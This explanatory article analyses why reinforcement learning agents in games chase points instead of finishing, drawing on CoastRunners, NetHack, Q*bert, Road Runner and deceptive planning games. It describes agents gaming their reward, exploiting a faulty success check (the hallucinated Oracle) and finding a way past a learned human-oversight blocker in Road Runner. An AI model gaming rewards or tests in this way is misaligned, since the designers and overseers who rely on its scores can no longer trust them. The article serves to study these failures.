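# Short-term reward against task completion in games: how the conflict arises and what agents learn from it

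## Scoring points and finishing the game

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers have long used video games to develop the method, because games take few resources to run and most already keep score. But a game's score doesn't always measure progress toward its goal. A racing game may give points for hitting targets along the course, and a dungeon game for killing monsters. A program that learns from those points may get very good at earning them and never cross the finish line or leave the dungeon. This can happen for several reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

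### How an agent learns a game

The program that plays is called the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an available action, such as moving left. The state might include where the walls and monsters are and how much health is left. The game then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward, which is often zero. An episode is one playthrough, from the start to a win, a loss or a time limit.

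The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. "More reward" here means more over the long run. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards weighted less:

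$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of all the rewards. With γ = 0.9, each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. This definition doesn't include winning, so training pushes an agent towards finishing the game only to the extent that finishing raises the return.

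### Why designers train on points

Rewarding an agent only for finishing the game can work if it occasionally finishes by chance, because training then has a success to reinforce. In many games, however, the agent never finishes by chance.

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is a well-studied case. The player has to descend through more than fifty randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet and get it out again, which players call ascension. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a test bed for reinforcement learning in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. People rarely win. On one public server, about 0.96% of games in January 2024 ended in ascension, according to statistics cited in *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023). A winning game can run to hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024), a set of game benchmarks for language models. An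 untrained agent pressing keys more or less at random will in practice never win. If only a win is rewarded, every episode returns zero and the agent can't learn which actions are better. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, where they note that ascension is easy to detect but too rare to give a usable learning signal.

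Designers therefore train agents on a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the intended task, here ascension. Küttler and colleagues thought ascension out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future and recommended using the in-game score in the meantime. The score goes up with dungeon depth, kills, gold and knowledge of items, so it tracks progress to some degree. But they noted that expert players can win while keeping their score low, and that the scores of winning games ranged from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. They also thought that training agents to maximise the score would probably not be enough to solve the game.

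The doubts were justified. In a public competition the following year, many teams raised their score in ways that limited how deep they got into the dungeon, as *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports. Researchers still train on the score, but some no longer use it as the measure of success. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a paper on language agents that write their skills as code, uses changes in score as the training reward and a separate progress metric as its main measure of how far an agent gets.

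Designers can also keep the reward for winning and add smaller ones, called shaping rewards, for useful steps along the way. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents on a simplified real-time strategy game, gives +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, but also +1 for each resource harvested, +1 for each valid attack order and +4 for each combat unit produced. Harvesting ten resources therefore earns as much reward as winning, and the paper acknowledges that an agent can gain more from such activities than from a win. For reporting, it tracks wins and losses separately from the shaped reward. The paper avoids very large rewards, including for wins, because anecdotal experience suggested that they can make the learning algorithms perform worse.

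### The coin and the exit

A much smaller game is enough to show the conflict. An agent stands at a fork, and its intended task is to reach the exit, which is five steps to the right. The exit is worth 10 and ends the episode. A coin worth 1 is one step to the left, but if the agent goes that way, a door shuts behind it for good. The agent is then in a locked state, a position from which it can no longer complete the task.

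The game comes in three versions, which differ only in what happens to the coin. The totals below are undiscounted (γ = 1).

| Version | Total on the left | Total on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The coin appears once | 1 | 10 |
| The coin respawns every 5 steps | 1 per coin, with no upper limit if the episode never ends | 10 |
| The coin is removed | 0 | 10 |

With one coin or none, the exit is the better choice. With a respawning coin, the better choice depends on how long the episode lasts. The agent collects a coin at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on, so the left path's total reward equals the exit's with the tenth coin, at step 46, and exceeds it with the eleventh, at step 51. The agent should therefore finish if the episode lasts 45 steps, but stay behind the door collecting coins if it lasts 51 or more. A boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, probably the best-known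 example in the field, had found this kind of respawning reward.

The coin is worth 1 in both versions that have one, so the list of rewards (coin 1, exit 10) is the same for the game in which finishing is optimal and the game in which it is not. Dharna and colleagues also conclude that a designer has to examine the reward together with the environment.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent does well under the proxy reward and badly under the true one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy is "hackable" if some policy scores strictly higher than another under the proxy but strictly lower under the true reward. This is a weak condition. Take the single-coin version, and let the true reward be the chance of reaching the exit. One policy goes right in one episode out of twenty and otherwise stands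 still, so it averages 0.5 points and finishes 5% of the time. Another always goes left, earns 1 point and never finishes. The second policy scores higher under the proxy, so the proxy is hackable, even though the policy that maximises it finishes every time. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that hackability alone is not enough to predict whether training will produce a good or bad policy. That also requires knowing which objective the training used and how well the learner optimised it.

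### Three causes of the same failure

Suppose a trained agent reaches the fork and turns left, and the door shuts. An observer sees it take a quick reward and give up the chance to finish the game. At least three faults can produce this behaviour.

One possibility is that the reward is wrong, so that the policy with the highest total reward does not finish the game. The respawning coin in a long episode is an example, where the agent has solved the problem it was set. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and they warn that better algorithms can make matters worse. A strong learner finds the high-scoring loop, whereas a weak one may miss it and stumble towards the exit. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) supports this with experiments on nine faulty proxy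 rewards across four environments, in which agents were trained on the proxy and then judged by the true reward. For some of the proxies, behaviour became abruptly worse as the network's capacity grew. The remedy therefore has to be a change to the reward or to the game, such as rewarding the agent for the coin only once or stopping the coin from respawning.

The objective may also undervalue finishing even when the rewards are fine. In the single-coin version, the exit is worth 10 and the coin 1 before discounting, but the exit is five steps away and the coin is one. With a low enough γ, the exit's discounted reward is smaller than the coin's. Turning left is then optimal under the training objective, and more training will only make the agent turn left more reliably. The solution is to change γ, or whatever else cuts off the future, such as a time limit that is too short.

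Arguably, this is a fault in the training method, and the task description does not need to change. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat tasks with a natural end as undiscounted, and regard discounting as something researchers add to help deep reinforcement learning solve them. On that view, raising γ does not change the task. But raising γ does not fix a faulty reward either. If the coin respawns and the episode has no end, a γ close to 1 makes the left path *more* attractive, because the agent gives more weight to later coins.

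The remaining possibility is that finishing is best under the objective, even with discounting, but the agent has never found the exit. If each step offers four moves and only one leads towards the exit, five random moves will reach the exit on average once in 1,024 attempts, while a single random move will reach the coin once in four. The policy may well settle on the coin before the agent has reached the exit even once, and the more often the agent goes for the coin, the less often it tries anything else. An agent that plans ahead can fail in a similar way if it looks only three steps ahead, because it will find the coin but not the exit, which is five steps away.

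*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, calls this kind of shortfall the "reward-result gap". It lists sparse rewards, training that stalls early and too little exploration among the reasons an agent with a correct reward may still behave badly. The natural remedies change the learner, for example by adding exploration or deepening its search. Making the exit worth 100 would not help an agent that has never reached it, because that reward has never appeared in its training data.

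These faults are harder to separate in practice than in the fork example. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that the reward may sometimes need tailoring to an agent's weaknesses, so a designer might reasonably alter a correct reward because the learner is limited. A trail of small coins along the right-hand path would help an agent that explores poorly. If those coins respawn, though, the designer has replaced a learning problem with a reward problem, because the agent can keep collecting coins instead of finishing the game.

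### Telling the causes apart

A little arithmetic is often enough for a diagnosis, and it does not require any retraining. Knox and colleagues propose checking a reward function by taking two courses of events, one of which people clearly prefer, and computing the return of each. For a game, the two courses would be what the agent did and what the designer wanted it to do. If the agent's course has the higher undiscounted total, the reward is at fault. If it has the lower total but comes out ahead once the training discount and time limit are applied, the objective is at fault. If the finishing course is ahead on both counts, suspicion falls on the learner. (This clears the reward only as far as those two courses go. There might be a third, even more lucrative way of not finishing that the agent has yet to discover.)

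Knox and colleagues tested reward functions from research on self-driving cars by comparing the total reward for a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with the total for a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both totals, seven gave the crash a higher total. A better learning algorithm would not have fixed this. They also found that readers often cannot tell from published results whether a policy performs badly because of a bad reward or because of poor optimisation of a good one. Of eight papers with shaping rewards that they examined closely, only three reported the return that the trained policies achieved. The others gave measures such as collision rates, which could be bad for either reason.

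When the outcome is uncertain, comparing two fixed courses of action is not enough. Knox and colleagues mention a game in which the agent can finish the level immediately with a single action, or go after more points first and risk running out of time. Suppose the reward is 10 for finishing now, 15 for finishing with the extra points, and 5 for running out of time with the points in hand. If the agent goes after the points and has probability p of finishing in time, its expected reward is 15p + 5(1 − p), which equals 10 at p = 0.5. Although these rewards rank the outcomes sensibly, the best policy gives up a certain finish whenever p is above 0.5. A designer who would accept at most a one-in-twenty risk of not finishing needs different numbers, such as a much lower reward for points collected in an unfinished level.

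The discussion so far covers behaviour in the kinds of situation the agent was trained on. A policy may finish every training level and then, in a new level, competently head for something else that coincided with the finish during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as a distinct problem because it can occur even when the reward is specified perfectly. Comparing returns at the fork would not reveal the fault, since it only appears once the level changes.

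## Rewards that can be collected forever without finishing

In the fork example, a respawning coin made staying behind the door worth more than the exit in any long enough episode. Real games produce the same result when a reward comes back after the agent collects it, the agent has a repeatable route back to it (a cycle), and finishing reduces how much more the agent can collect, either by ending the episode or by moving the agent to a part of the game with less reward. All three conditions are necessary. An agent can't keep collecting a reward that it can't get back to, and it has no reason to avoid finishing if the points keep coming afterward.

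Rewards other than objects can also recur. In StarCraft II, the reward came from an enemy shield that recharged between attacks. In Pokémon, animated flowers and water kept triggering a bonus for new-looking screens.

### When another lap beats finishing

Suppose a racing agent has reached the finish line. Crossing it earns F points and ends the episode. The agent can instead follow a farming route that takes k steps, gives c points at the end, and returns it to the line with the same choice.

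With no discounting and no time limit, taking another lap is always better than finishing now, because the agent gains c points and can still collect the F points afterwards. The same is true after every lap, so the agent never finishes, however large F is.

Discounting puts a price on the delay. Going round once and then finishing is worth γᵏ(c + F), since both payments arrive k steps from now. That exceeds F when

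$$c > F\left(\gamma^{-k} - 1\right)$$

The agent faces the same choice after each lap, so if one lap is worthwhile, it should keep circling forever. Comparing F with the value of endless laps gives the same condition. If F = 1,000 and k = 20, an agent with γ = 0.99 should do another lap only if the lap earns more than about 223 points. With γ = 0.999, just over 20 points is enough. If a lap earns 100 points, the first agent should therefore finish and the second should keep circling.

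When a game has a time limit, the best undiscounted policy is to farm until the last possible moment and then finish, provided that finishing earns a reward, the agent can tell how much time is left, and the finish stays reachable. If all the points come from things along the way, the agent has no reason to stop farming, even at the end.

Designers who add shaping rewards can choose them so that the rewards around any closed loop sum to zero, using a theorem discussed later under the design of intermediate rewards. The points in a commercial game lack this property because the game's designers created them to entertain people.

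### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing web game. OpenAI trained an agent on it through Universe, its software for training and measuring agents on existing games. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward them for getting round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

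The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circle so that it reached them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

OpenAI reports in the post that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. By the test from the previous section, the fault therefore lies with the reward, and a stronger learner would presumably have kept circling, with fewer collisions. The 20% figure is quoted more often but is weaker evidence, because human players who are trying to win a race are not trying to maximise points. An agent could outscore them and still have been able to earn more points by racing.

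The result also depended on details outside the list of rewards, such as how quickly the targets reappeared. If they had taken twice as long, the same circle would have earned roughly half as much, and the agent would have scored well below human players. OpenAI's short blog post gives no figures for the episode length, the discount factor or the number of training runs. It shows that an agent can learn to circle for points in an unmodified game, but not how long an episode must be for circling to earn more than finishing the race, or how reliably agents learn to do so.

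OpenAI suggested several remedies in the post but did not test them there. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish. People could rate the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thought that very little feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one, since racing games usually reward finishing. OpenAI pointed out that this inference could also go wrong, because an agent trained on many games where driving off the road is barely penalized might carry that assumption into a setting where it matters much more.

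### Camping in NetHack

The in-game score used as a proxy for ascension includes points for killing monsters, and new monsters keep appearing on levels the player has already explored. An agent can therefore keep earning points near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are weak, without ever heading for the amulet.

*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* reports that the organisers ranked entries first by number of ascensions (completed games), then by median score and then by mean score. No agent ascended, so the median decided the order. The agent's character varied between games, from strong fighters such as Valkyries and Samurai to fragile characters such as Tourists and Healers. To raise its median, a team has to improve its weaker games, because extra points in a game already above the median don't change it.

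Some teams' agents quit a game once they had passed a certain score, to avoid using up the evaluation time. Quitting accounts for 46% of the best neural entry's recorded endings. Other agents stayed on the top levels, where a weak character is safer. The levels reached by the first and third neural entries suggest that they left the first level only when the character fell through a hole or teleported by accident.

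This camping was only partly learned. The organisers describe an *intentional* restriction to the upper levels, and many of the entries were hand-written programs that learned nothing. Even the best neural entry was a hybrid, in which fixed rules chose between skills and a neural network handled only the fighting. Its designers probably chose to keep it in the upper levels. To a large extent, people found this exploit by looking at how the organisers would rank them. That makes it weaker evidence about what training discovers, although it shows how strongly the score favoured staying put.

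Camping in NetHack also has a limit that the lagoon lacked, because characters need to eat and those that don't explore run out of food. The organisers thought the restriction to the top levels had likely contributed to the very high number of starvation deaths.

In NetHack, an agent that could win would also score far more by winning than by camping. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, while a game that ends in ascension scores at least 12,200 and winning human games average 6.98 million. The score therefore conflicts with the goal only for a player too weak to get far. The failure in NetHack came from a flawed proxy combined with a limited learner, whereas in CoastRunners the proxy was enough to produce it.

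A later paper, *Motif* (2023), suggests that the NetHack score doesn't reliably lead to camping. The agent trained only on the score rushed down the dungeon, because reaching new levels and picking up the gold there both earned points, and it met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to survive them. The paper's method, also called Motif, adds a second reward. A language model chooses between pairs of the game's text messages, and a separate network learns to turn those choices into rewards. Agents trained on this second reward alone killed more monsters, lived longer and got a higher game score than agents trained on the score. The score-trained agents therefore failed at least partly because they hadn't learned to maximize the score.

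Measuring progress by depth wouldn't entirely solve the evaluation problem either. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* points out that a sensible player sometimes backtracks, revisits earlier levels or enters a side branch of the dungeon.

### A hallucinated Oracle

A designer can remove the incentive to farm monsters by rewarding the agent only for reaching a goal. In one task in the NetHack environment, the agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, and nothing for anything else. Before Motif, no method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

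However, this agent almost never went past the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, which it killed and ate. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees other creatures under false and changing appearances. The agent then stayed close to some monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The environment's success test checked whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it recorded the task as complete.

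In this case the agent collects its reward only once, and nothing respawns. The program that checked whether the agent had reached the goal was faulty. The case still belongs with the farming cases because it limits an obvious remedy for them. Replacing points with a reward for finishing helps only if the environment can detect when the agent has finished.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find the trick. *Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that separately lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when combined. This description seems to slightly understate the problem with the task reward. That reward was already flawed, and the flaw was harmless on its own mainly because an agent trained only on the task reward learned nothing useful. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive, which allowed it to exploit the flaw.

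When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions without much changing their meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Motif also performed well, though with a lower success rate, in a version of the task where success during hallucination didn't count, so the intended solution was evidently learnable. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) still uses the original task as a hard problem with a rare reward, but notes that agents can solve it by reward hacking. A success rate on this task is therefore hard to interpret unless someone also checks which levels the agent visited.

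### Dying as part of the cycle

Many Atari games give the player several lives, and an agent can build a profitable cycle that includes losing one.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and has to change their colours to complete the level. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of a network, plays a game with each, and shifts the network towards the copies that scored best. One resulting agent gathered some points and then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn an extra one, so it could repeat this over and over.

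The training set-up made this possible because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after a death, up to 25,000 steps, so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. If the first death had ended the episode, jumping off would also have stopped the agent from collecting more points. The method selects networks by their total score, without discounting later rewards, so the behaviour did not come from an objective that undervalued the future.

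The same experiments found a second, stranger way to score in Q\*bert. The agent completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game didn't advance to the next round. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. The agent was exploiting a bug rather than scoring as the game's designers had intended. The exploit was also unreliable, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. In the game Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear to collect points for each new arrival, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility had run out.

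Road Runner, a game based on the cartoon, has a different kind of cycle. The player runs from the Coyote and earns points for eating birdseed, among other things. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment on the first level because they then replay part of it. They earn more this way than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, a policy that beats all similar policies but isn't the best overall. The problem lies largely with the learner, since an agent that had mastered the second level would have less reason to die on the first, but it also depends on the rule that lets the player repeat a high-scoring stretch.

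Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent the exploit with human oversight. A person watched the agent play for four and a half hours and blocked any action that would get it killed on the first level. A second network, trained to imitate the person's decisions, then took over. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a new version of the trick: it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The blocking network apparently failed to detect the danger in that unusual position. The researchers corrected mistakes in the network's training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

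The researchers also tested a penalty for dying that exceeded the best total reward an agent could earn, so an agent could never gain by dying. The rate of deaths still did not appear to fall to zero. They investigated a similar result in Pong and found that the agent kept forgetting that a mistake was bad, and periodically had to repeat it to relearn this. Correcting the reward may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

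### Do more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more?

The most direct test of whether better learners do more harm with a flawed reward is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The researchers varied the parameter counts of their networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, with these results for the nine proxies:

| Environment | Flawed proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
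|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic cases, the network controls a car waiting to merge onto a highway. The true objective includes short journeys for everyone, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. The cars on the highway, which outnumber the stopped car, no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises. But the stopped car never arrives, so the average journey gets longer. This failure is much like the boat's, because the score improves when the vehicle never completes its trip.

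The researchers call these sudden changes phase transitions. They matter in practice because someone testing larger and larger networks might see nothing wrong until the behaviour changes completely. Checking that the proxy and the true reward are correlated doesn't protect against this, because in most cases the two had a strong positive correlation across an agent's episodes and the true reward still fell. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

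Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so the experiments also varied other factors. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In the epidemic task, more accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

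This is good evidence that more optimisation can worsen the results of a flawed reward, but it's weaker evidence about games. The proxies were flawed by design, and with four of the nine, the true reward didn't fall as networks grew. Riverraid is the only game in the set, and neither of its proxies led to worse results in larger networks. One of them rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, while the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored higher. Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or getting anywhere. Two of the five falls in true reward depend on how the true objective is defined. In the epidemic task, larger networks kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by acting early,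 and did worse only because the true reward also included the political cost of early restrictions. In the insulin task, they reduced health risks but spent more money.

Later work on games fits the idea that more capable agents are more likely to find flaws, but doesn't settle it. The hallucination trick appeared only in agents that Motif's extra reward had made better at surviving. But the agent trained with reworded instructions was also capable and missed the flaw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

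The effect of greater capability probably depends on why the agent is in the loop. If the loop gives more reward than anything else available, as in CoastRunners, a stronger learner should find it sooner and stick to it. A stronger learner has a better chance of leaving the loop if it is only the first decent source of reward the agent found.

### Did the agent just play the game as scored?

One can object that nothing went wrong in these cases. The points in CoastRunners come from the game itself, and a person playing for a high score might also circle the lagoon. On this view, the researchers misunderstood the game.

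Part of this objection is true, and OpenAI would agree, since it blames the reward function in its post. The objection also helps correct some descriptions of the case. *Incident 65*, the AI Incident Database's entry for CoastRunners, seems right to classify the case as a "specification" problem, in which a system's behaviour departs from its designer's intentions. But the entry also has a machine-generated label for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent pursued anything except the score it was trained on.

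*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward function as misspecified when the policy an agent derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations. By this definition, a reward can be misspecified even when the policy is legal under the rules of the game. The same score could be well specified for a user who wants a high-scoring player and misspecified for one who wants a racer. OpenAI wanted to measure racing, but its benchmark would have ranked a boat that never finishes above one that wins. *Expectation Alignment* attributes such mismatches to users' false beliefs about the agent and to their limited ability to predict what behavior a reward will produce. The second explanation fits CoastRunners well.

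The loop is also often a poor way to score, contrary to what the objection assumes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that in Bank Heist, an agent discovered that bonuses reappear when the player changes level. It took the same bonus again and again until the game timed out, and failed to reach a good score. Agents quickly found very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, and spent the whole of training on them. Training limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agents weren't maximising the exact score, and a loop of small bonuses was worth more to them than it would have been to a human player. "Played as scored" is therefore an inaccurate description of what they did. The Road Runner agent likewise earned less than a better player could, and the winning NetHack entry's median score was less than a thousandth of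 the average score for an ascension.

The objection is weakest for the hallucinated Oracle. Under NetHack's rules, a monster that looks like the Oracle to a hallucinating character is still a monster. The test that accepted it was part of the learning environment that researchers had built around the game, so the agent passed their test without finding the real Oracle, as they had meant it to.

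## Early rewards that close off later success

Unlike the reward in CoastRunners, the rewards in the fork with a single coin are sound, but taking the nearer one rules out the larger. In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) built a set of small games around traps of this kind and ran several dozen game-playing programs on them. In most of these games, a player who gets the highest possible score has also played as the designers wanted, so a low score points to a problem with the program or the limits it plays under rather than the scoring.

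They call a game deceptive if its reward structure, or some other aspect of it, leads an agent away from the best overall policy. The game gives no false information. The agent sees the whole state, and the programs in this experiment also had a forward model, a simulator that shows what any action would lead to. An agent with unlimited computing power could use the simulator to try every possible sequence of actions, and no game of this kind would fool it. Real agents have to take shortcuts, and a shortcut relies on some assumption about what games are usually like. A deceptive game violates the assumption. (Any intention to deceive belongs to the designer, as Anderson and colleagues are careful to say.)

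### Greed, smoothness and generality

*Deceptive Games* describes three such assumptions and a trap for each.

Many programs consider only the near future, on the assumption that nearby rewards will eventually lead to the largest ones. A greed trap, such as the fork with one coin, offers a small early reward that makes a later, larger one unattainable. In a variant that uses only delay, one action gives a small reward now and another gives a much larger one after a long wait.

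Other programs rely on good solutions lying near other good solutions. They can't try every sequence of actions, so they try a sample and concentrate on the directions that have looked promising. In a smoothness trap, the best route lies among many that end badly. Suppose the best route passes three enemies, and a program choosing moves at random gets past each of them one time in ten. Only one attempt in a thousand will reach the prize, and the others will make that direction look bad. Looking further ahead doesn't help much, because the program fails by trying too few sequences.

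The last assumption is that an object will keep behaving as it has so far. An agent that has met one deadly enemy can save a lot of effort by avoiding all enemies of that type. A generality trap involves a rule that nearly always holds but has an important exception.

### The rules of the games

In the first level of DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between a path with a few coins nearby and a path with more coins further away, and a wall then closes behind it so it can't turn back. Both paths lead to a win, so an agent that takes the nearer coins still wins but scores less. The second level adds piranhas that chase the agent. In the third, if the agent spends too long collecting coins, enemies cut off the way out and it loses.

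In SisterSaviour, scorpions guard three hostages, and the agent can't hurt the scorpions until it has rescued all three hostages. It rescues a hostage by walking onto the hostage's square. A rescue earns 1 point, killing a hostage earns 2, and killing a scorpion earns 14. Killing all the hostages earns 6 points and loses the game, while rescuing them and killing one scorpion earns 17. A program that looks only a few steps ahead shoots a hostage because that earns more than a rescue. The first shot puts it in a locked state, since rescuing the other two hostages no longer lets it kill the scorpions.

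In Flower, a seed is worth nothing when it appears and grows into a flower worth 10 points. Picking it at any stage restarts the growth from zero. An early pick does no permanent harm, but an impatient agent keeps resetting the growth before the flower reaches its full value.

In Invest, the agent can give up points to gain more later. It collects coins and can hand some of them to one of three bankers by walking onto that banker, who disappears and later pays back a larger sum. The agent loses if its score goes below zero and otherwise wins when time runs out. In the 2018 version, the Green banker turns 3 points into 8, the Red banker 7 into 15, and the Blue banker 5 into 10.

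The game WaferThinMints is an example of the generality trap. The agent earns a point for each of the first nine items it eats, but the tenth kills it. One of the game's two levels ends when time runs out, and the other has an exit the agent can use at any time.

The set also includes DeceptiZelda and an older game, Butterflies. In DeceptiZelda, the agent can take a safe exit close by or a more rewarding route past deadly spiders. In Butterflies, the agent has to catch every butterfly, but butterflies that touch cocoons release more butterflies. An agent that waits and protects only the last cocoon can therefore score much more than one that wins quickly.

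### Thirty-six planners

The programs came from the General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), in which entrants write one program to play many arcade games it has not seen before. They plan rather than learn, using the forward model at each move to search through possible futures and pick an action. Anderson and colleagues ran each of 36 programs ten times on each of eleven levels (360 runs per level) and counted the runs that met a standard they called rational.

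| Level | Standard for rational play | Rational runs out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Take the richer path | 116 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | Win with at least 5 points | 79 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | Win with at least 10 points | 138 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | Win with at least 10 points | 4 |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | Complete the dangerous route and get back to the exit | 13 |
| SisterSaviour | Score 20 | 14 |
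| Butterflies | Win with more than 30 points | 158 |
| Flower | Score at least 30 | 133 |
| Invest | Invest any amount without losing | 124 |
| WaferThinMints 1 (no exit) | Score 9 and survive | 235 |
| WaferThinMints 2 (exit) | Score 9, then leave | 48 |

No program succeeded in every level. The 14 successes in SisterSaviour came from only four programs, and the best succeeded in six of its ten runs. The standard for success in SisterSaviour may be slightly too strict. Three rescues and one defeated scorpion give 17 points, so reaching the required 20 takes a second scorpion, although the paper's description mentions defeating only one enemy.

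Anderson and colleagues argue that more sophisticated programs should be more vulnerable to traps because they depend more on assumptions about typical games. Their results only mildly support this. Some programs that usually finish near the top of the competition ranked lower, such as maastCTS2, which came fifteenth, while IceLab, which had never finished above tenth, came first. But nearly all the simplest searches in the set were at the bottom, so sophistication still helped overall, though it hurt on particular levels.

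The evidence on generalising is also thin. Most programs did well on the first level of WaferThinMints, as expected of planners that can simulate the tenth item and see that it kills them. Three otherwise decent programs did badly, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that these three build general rules about objects. One of them, SJA86, succeeded only once in its first ten runs but is listed with 8 successes in 20 in a second experiment, which suggests that it can recognise the exception. The second experiment's figures are also inconsistent with the first's. They appear to include the first ten runs, yet they show 2 rational runs of Invest for IceLab, which had 10 in the first ten alone.

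### Why greedy search passed the greed trap

The Greedy Search program took the richer path in all ten runs of DeceptiCoins 1 but failed every run of the second and third levels. This seems odd because the first level is meant to trap greedy programs.

*Deceptive Games* doesn't explain the result, but the word "greedy" in the program's name is probably misleading. In search algorithms, it usually means that the program next examines the option that looks best so far, not that it looks only one step ahead. Anderson and colleagues classify this program as a tree search, and the first level is small, so its search may well have reached the coins on the richer path.

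A greed trap catches a program only if its search finds the small reward and misses the large one. If the search finds both, the program picks the larger, and if it finds neither, the program wanders and may take the right path by luck. Whether a level is a trap therefore depends on how large it is compared with how far the program searches, so a program that passes a small level can fail a larger version of it.

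Taking the richer path in all ten runs is also weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The first level has no enemies and probably nothing random, so a program that makes no random choices will do the same thing every time. Seven of the 36 programs took the richer path in every run and sixteen never did, but these counts don't show how many of the seven planned to. A program that prefers moving right for an unrelated reason, such as the order in which it tries actions, would also take that path every time.

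### When winning is the early reward

The two levels of WaferThinMints differ mainly in the exit. The number of programs that reached the maximum score at least once fell from 26 in the first level to 8 in the second, although the change ought to make the game easier. Only six programs reached the maximum in both levels. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop to a new greed trap, in which the programs won straight away instead of staying to collect more points.

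In this level, finishing the game is the tempting early reward, and the agent gives up points to get it. The same is true of taking the safe exit in DeceptiZelda 1 and of catching the butterflies too soon. These are failures only if the score matters more than winning. The programs were written for a competition that ranks them on each game by number of wins and uses the average score to break ties, according to *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (Anderson, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the same games. A program that leaves with four mints has secured the win, which matters most in that ranking, so calling it irrational applies a standard that its author was not aiming at.

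SisterSaviour is the clearest example in the set of a game where taking early points makes the agent lose. An agent can also lose the third level of DeceptiCoins by staying to collect too many coins.

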